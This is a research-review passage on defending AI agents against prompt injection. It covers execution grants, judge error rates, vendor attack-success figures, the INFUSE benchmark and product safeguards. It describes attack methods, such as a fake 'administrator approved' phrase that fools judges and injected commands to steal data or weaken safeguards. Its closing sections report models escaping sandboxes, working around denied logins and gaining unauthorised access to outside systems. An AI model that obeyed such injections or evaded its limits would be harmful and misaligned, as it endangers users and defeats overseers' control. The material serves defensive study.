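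*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent such mistakes with payments and other high-risk actions. Its gate evaluates an action only once the recipient, amount and every other detail are filled in. The action must satisfy a basic policy and a second, more changeable policy, which can add to the basic requirements but cannot weaken them. A requirement for evidence is met only if the evidence is valid, not if it is missing, expired, conflicting or unknown.

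If the action passes, the software can issue an *execution grant*, which authorizes only that action. The grant is valid for one use, unless it expires or somebody revokes it first. The software checks it again when the agent uses it.

Suppose the user approves a $400 payment to Harlow's listed account. If an email then leads the assistant to substitute another account, the gate rejects the new payment because it does not match the grant. If a network error makes the assistant try again after the money has been sent, the grant has already been used and cannot authorize a second payment.

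Wu and colleagues tested this last property on a small implementation for transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one process tried to revoke a grant while another tried to use it, and every trial ended in a valid state. The implementation kept its records only in memory, and its developers, who include employees of a security company, do not claim it is ready for real use.

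Execution grants protect a decision after somebody has made it. If the user approves the false invoice, the software will issue a valid grant for the wrong payment. Wu and colleagues state that their design does not establish whether the recorded intent matches what the user wanted or whether the evidence is true.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Software can apply the invoice table without error because this only requires comparing numbers and names. Rules about personal data, or about whether an invoice looks genuine, need a judge, whose mistakes add up over a long task even if its error rate is small.

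Suppose a judge wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate actions, and its errors are independent. The probability that it interrupts a task of 30 legitimate steps at least once is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

A false-block rate that sounds low can still interrupt many long tasks. To interrupt only 5% of 30-step tasks, the judge could wrongly block only about 0.17% of legitimate actions. Bhattarai and Vu set a target of under 5% false blocks. If that figure applies to single actions, a gate at the limit would interrupt about 79% of 30-step tasks, which would be hard to reconcile with their other target of losing less than 10% of task success. These calculations assume that errors are independent. Real errors may cluster in certain tasks, which would leave more of the others uninterrupted, and an agent can sometimes recover from a block.

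Missed violations add up in the same way when an attacker can keep trying.

Making the judge stricter lowers the miss rate but raises the false-block rate. Ray's second theorem is that any given information allows a best possible trade-off between the two, which no combination of models using only that information can beat. The gate needs more information, such as the supplier list or the phone call, to improve on that trade-off.

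Ray's tests show how poor the trade-off between catching attacks and allowing legitimate instructions can be. He gave 23 judges 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals. He set each judge's threshold with conformal calibration, the method that *Robots That Ask For Help* uses to decide when to ask a person. With a target of at most 10% missed attacks, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% but blocked 78.0% of the legitimate instructions. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block every instruction.

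The result at 5% probably reflects the sample more than the judges. To support a 5% miss rate, this method needs at least 19 examples of violations, even if the judge catches them all. Ray split the 35 violations into two halves, so each half had at most 18. Longer tasks need far more data. His fourth theorem guarantees that at most a fraction δ of episodes will be unsafe if the miss rate per step is at most δ divided by the number of steps. To keep unsafe episodes to 1% when each has 30 steps, the judge can miss at most one in 3,000 violations, and supporting that rate would take at least 2,999 examples. If a designer can collect whole episodes, a second version of the theorem doesn't require dividing by the number of steps, and 99 episodes could be enough.

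These guarantees also assume that future violations resemble the examples, and an attacker can make sure that they don't. Ray added a short phrase to each instruction claiming that an administrator had approved it. This raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. His fifth theorem adjusts the guarantee for such an attacker:

risk ≤ δ + *H* × η

*H* is the number of steps and η is the most the attacker can raise the miss rate at each step. With δ at 1%, *H* at 30 and η at 0.2, the right-hand side is 6.01. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A gate that depends on a judge is therefore open to the same kind of persuasion as the agent it supervises.

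Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. One agent may stop after a block, while another tries a different attack. Ray proves that two such agents can behave identically in every test without a gate, so these tests cannot always predict how well a gate will work. To measure the effect of blocking, he ran a 7-billion-parameter agent on 949 AgentDojo episodes with no gate and again with each of two judges.

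| | No gate | 3-billion-parameter judge | 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Tool calls blocked | – | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented far more attacks, but largely by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger judge did little harm to the agent's work, and its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the smaller judge stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, while 5 others succeeded only when it was in place. Ray attributes those 5 to the task taking a different course. These results don't apply directly to today's leading models, which are much larger than the agent and judges tested.

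### What a gate still takes from interpretation

The gate checks a proposed payment against the invoice table in the same way whether the assistant proposed it because the user asked for it, because the assistant misunderstood, or because it followed instructions in an email. This is the main advantage of a gate over defences inside the model, because an attacker with full control of the model still cannot make it pay an unlisted account. But the gate also cannot distinguish a payment the user wants from an identical one the user doesn't want.

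Ray measured what happens when a judge also receives the source of the request. He presented each of 123 tool calls from AgentDojo twice with the same wording, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from a tool's output, so a check on the action alone would do no better than chance. A judge with 3 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as more suspicious in 56.1% of pairs, and one with 7 billion did so in 96.7%. Knowing the source can help a great deal, but a judge that relies on it has to interpret who is speaking, which a gate was supposed to avoid. FIDES instead carries the source in a label and can enforce a rule about it without a judge.

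The rules also depend on how someone interpreted the task. The user asked for invoices due this week, but the table has no column for the due date. As long as the total stayed within the daily limit, the table would allow an early payment or a second payment of a bill the user has already paid. A designer could add checks for the due date and for earlier payments, but would first have to decide what "this week" means and whether to believe the date in the supplier's email.

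A dispute over an invoice is harder to represent as a column. A disputed invoice can meet all three conditions, so the gate allows the payment unless somebody has recorded the dispute in a form the software can check.

Researchers working on gates are mostly open about this. In Alglave and Cousot's work, the application must supply both the policy and the interpretation of messages. Misra and colleagues note that people write, and need to review, the judgements in their plant profiles. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that a gate prevents actions the policy forbids, and acknowledge that a user with permission to send email can still send something harmful.

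Rules that stay the same for every payment are at least easier to check in advance than a model's reading of each email. Schneider recommends working out what a formal rule implies in particular situations and comparing the results with what people meant. A company could run last year's payments through the invoice table and look at each one where the table gave a different result from the staff's decision. That would probably reveal the missing due-date column, but not a problem that had never come up.

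## How well deployed agents hold up

A company that sells an invoice assistant would probably choose a model trained to resist injected instructions, limit what the assistant can reach, and perhaps have it ask the user before large payments. Its customers need to know how often attacks get through these defences combined. Developers of the leading models now publish some of these rates, usually in a *system card*, a document that reports the safety tests of a new model.

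### What developers report

Many of the published rates come from tests by Gray Swan, a security firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. One of its benchmarks uses attacks from its IPI (indirect prompt injection) Arena. Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on this benchmark for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model, and VentureBeat reports Opus 4.6's results in different settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers two of the company's models.

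The table shows attack success rates in percent. Where the attacker had several attempts, the figure is the percentage of cases in which at least one succeeded.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7 | 33.6 (10 attempts), 63 (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0 | 0 (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8 | 78.6 (200) |
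| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | – | 57.1 (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan IPI benchmark, run for Anthropic | 0.5 | 5.5 (15) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan IPI benchmark, run for Anthropic | 0.2 | 2.0 (15) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan IPI benchmark, run for OpenAI | – | 27.0 (15) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan IPI benchmark, run for OpenAI, safeguards on | – | 8.5 (15) |

An attacker who gets more attempts is much more likely to succeed, but the increase is smaller than it would be if attempts were independent. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and more than 99% in a hundred. The reported rate for a hundred attempts is 63%, which suggests that some scenarios resist even a persistent attacker while others fail quickly. A customer whose use resembles one of the weak scenarios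 is at much greater risk than the average indicates.

The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 never failed in a restricted coding environment but usually failed eventually when it operated a computer through its screen. One possible reason is that text in a screenshot arrives as part of a single image, with fewer signs of where it came from. The weakness persists in a newer model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of attacks through graphical interfaces.

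Results for web browsers are better. The claim in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rests on 129 test scenarios in which no attack on the browser agent succeeded. Even if those scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The article also notes that OpenAI had said in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

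Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a later model, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes. But in tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### Why the rates do not make a ranking

Anthropic and OpenAI both published results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's figures and 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's. Both tests used Gray Swan attacks, but not necessarily the same ones. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks from the arenas of the first two quarters of 2026. The seven-point difference between the two results for the same model is larger than Opus 5's 2.0% rate, so that rate and Astra's 8.5% don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

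Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger evidence, because both models were tested on the same benchmark and the gap was tenfold. The most resistant model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%. But Anthropic published this comparison in July, before Astra's release.

The companies also use the same name for tests that measure different things. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on, which is closer to what a customer gets. Anthropic ran most of its Haiku 5.5 tests without the extra protections it uses in production, which isolates what the model contributes.

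One system card can report very different attack success rates for the same model. In OpenAI's internal tests, indirect attacks succeeded against Astra in 0.21% of queries. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 0.21% per attempt, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent attempts succeeds is about 3%, still well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The attacks in the internal test come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI trains its models against attacks of this kind, so Astra may be better prepared for GPT-Red than for people using other methods. TechRepublic cautions that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that an attacker breaches a real product.

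### INFUSE

Outside researchers have less access to the models but no product to sell. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a large public competition organised by Mateusz Dziemian and others. Participants found over 8,000 successful attacks on 13 models in 41 realistic scenarios. Every model failed at least once, including leading systems with their deployed defences. However, without the number of attempts, the count of successes doesn't show how hard the attacks were.

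Nguyen and colleagues at Vanderbilt University built INFUSE to test agents that work through the command line. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, and 56 attacks that appear in places the agent would normally look, including files, file names and the output of commands. The attacks are designed to steal data, alter files, gain higher privileges, weaken safeguards or install untrusted software. Each test takes place in an isolated container, so the agent can run real commands without reaching outside systems.

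Across 19 models without defences, another language model judged that 19.6% of attacks succeeded, while checks for concrete evidence, such as a changed credential, gave 15.4%. The two measures often disagree because an agent can start following an instruction without finishing. In a sample of runs labelled by people, the judge also missed 24 of the 60 in which they found that the agent had complied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, because a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness.

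More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 followed 26.3% of the injected instructions, while the smaller GPT-5-Nano followed 8.4%. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as necessary steps in the user's task. It still completed that task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was finished would rarely notice anything wrong. These rates do not describe the current leaders, Opus 5 and Astra, which are newer than the models tested.

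Nguyen and colleagues then compared five defences on a selection of tasks and attacks where undefended agents were especially vulnerable. Prompt hardening puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow nothing else and repeats the rule after every result. Delimiters mark each result as file content or other untrusted data. Rewriting has the model paraphrase each result in neutral language before acting on it. Qwen Guard and Llama Guard are separate classifiers that screen each result.

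| Defence | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2 |
| Prompt hardening | 14.3 |
| Delimiters | 25.7 |
| Rewriting | 41.9 |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8 |
| Llama Guard | 44.0 |

The cheapest defence did best, but this ranking is not reliable. For four of the five models, the researchers tested the first three defences on only seven tasks and the classifiers on up to ten. The two classifiers are general chat-safety models, so their poor results are weak evidence about detectors designed for injections. Hardening also raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed by 42.4 percentage points but lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 16.9. Most importantly, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues had broken other prompt-based defences with adaptive attacks.

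### When a gate does not fit the agent

Another INFUSE result conflicts with the success of external checks on AgentDojo. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to their agent. For each task, software derived a policy from the user's request and blocked commands that the policy did not allow. On five models, neither check reduced successful attacks by clearly more than chance. With the Progent adaptation, the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Ray found that blocking a command can change what an agent does next, and this may have happened here.

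The agent's design probably explains much of the failure. An AgentDojo agent calls specific tools, such as one that sends a payment, while an INFUSE agent can write any shell command. One INFUSE attack gets the agent to turn on debugging options in a configuration file. An agent repairing a program may need to edit that file, so a rule that allows editing it can also allow the attack. Bhattarai and Vu had excluded free-form commands from their gate for a similar reason. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, which were not the full original systems.

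The checks also reduced the number of tasks agents completed. GPT-4o-mini completed 54.0% of tasks without a check, 31.5% with the one based on CaMeL and 17.0% with the one based on Progent. Meta SecAlign's training cut attack success from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For an agent with this much freedom, a defence inside the model worked better against fixed attacks than an external check that could not express the relevant rule.

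The software around a model can affect how often attacks succeed, even when nobody designed it as a defence. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked on their simple agent and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, with the same models. Only 102 of them, or 22.4%, worked again. Some of this drop would probably occur in any repeat, since the researchers had selected cases that succeeded the first time. GPT-4o-mini also completed just 13.6% of the user's tasks in Codex CLI, so some attacks there may have failed because the agent could complete few tasks of any kind.

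### What products combine

OpenAI trains Astra against automated attacks and adds several safeguards around it. One is a *confirmation policy*, written instructions on when the model should pause for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy's effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The table gives the percentage of runs with an outcome the user had not authorised.

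| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The policy greatly reduced the older model's mistakes but only slightly reduced Astra's, which were already fewer. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. Because the policy is text that the model has to interpret, it works only when the model recognises that an action needs approval. OpenAI made the test scenarios deliberately difficult, but a 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions would still be worrying in an assistant connected to a bank account.

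A second safeguard, Auto-review, is closer to an action gate. When Codex tries to run certain commands outside its sandbox, another model evaluates them and can block them. In OpenAI's tests of what happens after a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, nearly always by attempting a similar command, while Astra never did. A separate monitor also looks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools.

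Anthropic isolates Claude Code from the rest of the computer. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure enforces one barrier that limits the files the agent can reach and another that limits its network connections. Within those limits, the agent can work without asking for approval at every step, which is meant to reduce user fatigue. According to Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents, the model's behaviour is not a security control, and permission to connect to a site covers everything the agent might do there. If the invoice assistant may connect to the bank, network isolation alone cannot distinguish a correct payment from a wrong one.

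Microsoft combines hardened prompts, a detector called Prompt Shields, and *spotlighting*, which marks or transforms untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes these layers and notes that Microsoft also developed FIDES, the information-flow system. Google is similarly cautious about its office products, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

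Meta has proposed a simpler rule for limiting the damage. In a single session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted text, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The invoice assistant has all three, so under this rule a person would have to supervise it. The rule makes data theft harder, but an agent with only two can still do harm. One that processes strangers' emails and can delete files might obey an injected instruction to delete those files, even without access to anything private.

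### Injections on the public web

Benchmarks measure how agents respond to attacks, but not how often people attack them. In April 2026, Google published a study that searched for prompt injections on public web pages, using Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages each month. Researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, but most of the matches came from articles and research about prompt injection. Google's Gemini model therefore judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the page, and people then reviewed the results.

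Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners tried to get assistants to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were attempts to steal data. Others contained commands to delete the user's files, but Google considered them unlikely to work. Google also found few signs that attackers were using the advanced methods in published research.

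One group of site owners only asked assistants to add useful context to their summaries, which a reader might welcome. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists site owners and ordinary contributors, as well as attackers, as people who can place instructions in a page.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose 32%. Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a small number of pages. The search could also miss injections with unusual wording, and the archive excludes most social media and anything behind a login. It also contains no private email, which is how attackers would reach the invoice assistant. The study is therefore some reassurance about the open web in early 2026, but little about targeted attacks.

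### Exceeding the task without an injection

Agents can also exceed their permissions when no attacker is involved. In a test called Siren, Anthropic gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left useful resources outside the permitted area. Exame reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused these resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rates for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models were between 0.6% and 1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to leave the permitted area.

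In another set of more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the models could solve only by escaping, the rates were higher, at 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Its improvement may therefore be smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI found a similar decline between its own models. When blocked, for example by a denied login, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

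Some agents have crossed such boundaries into real systems. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. A gate that blocked outside connections might have prevented this, but separating instructions from data would not have, because the false description came from the people running the test.
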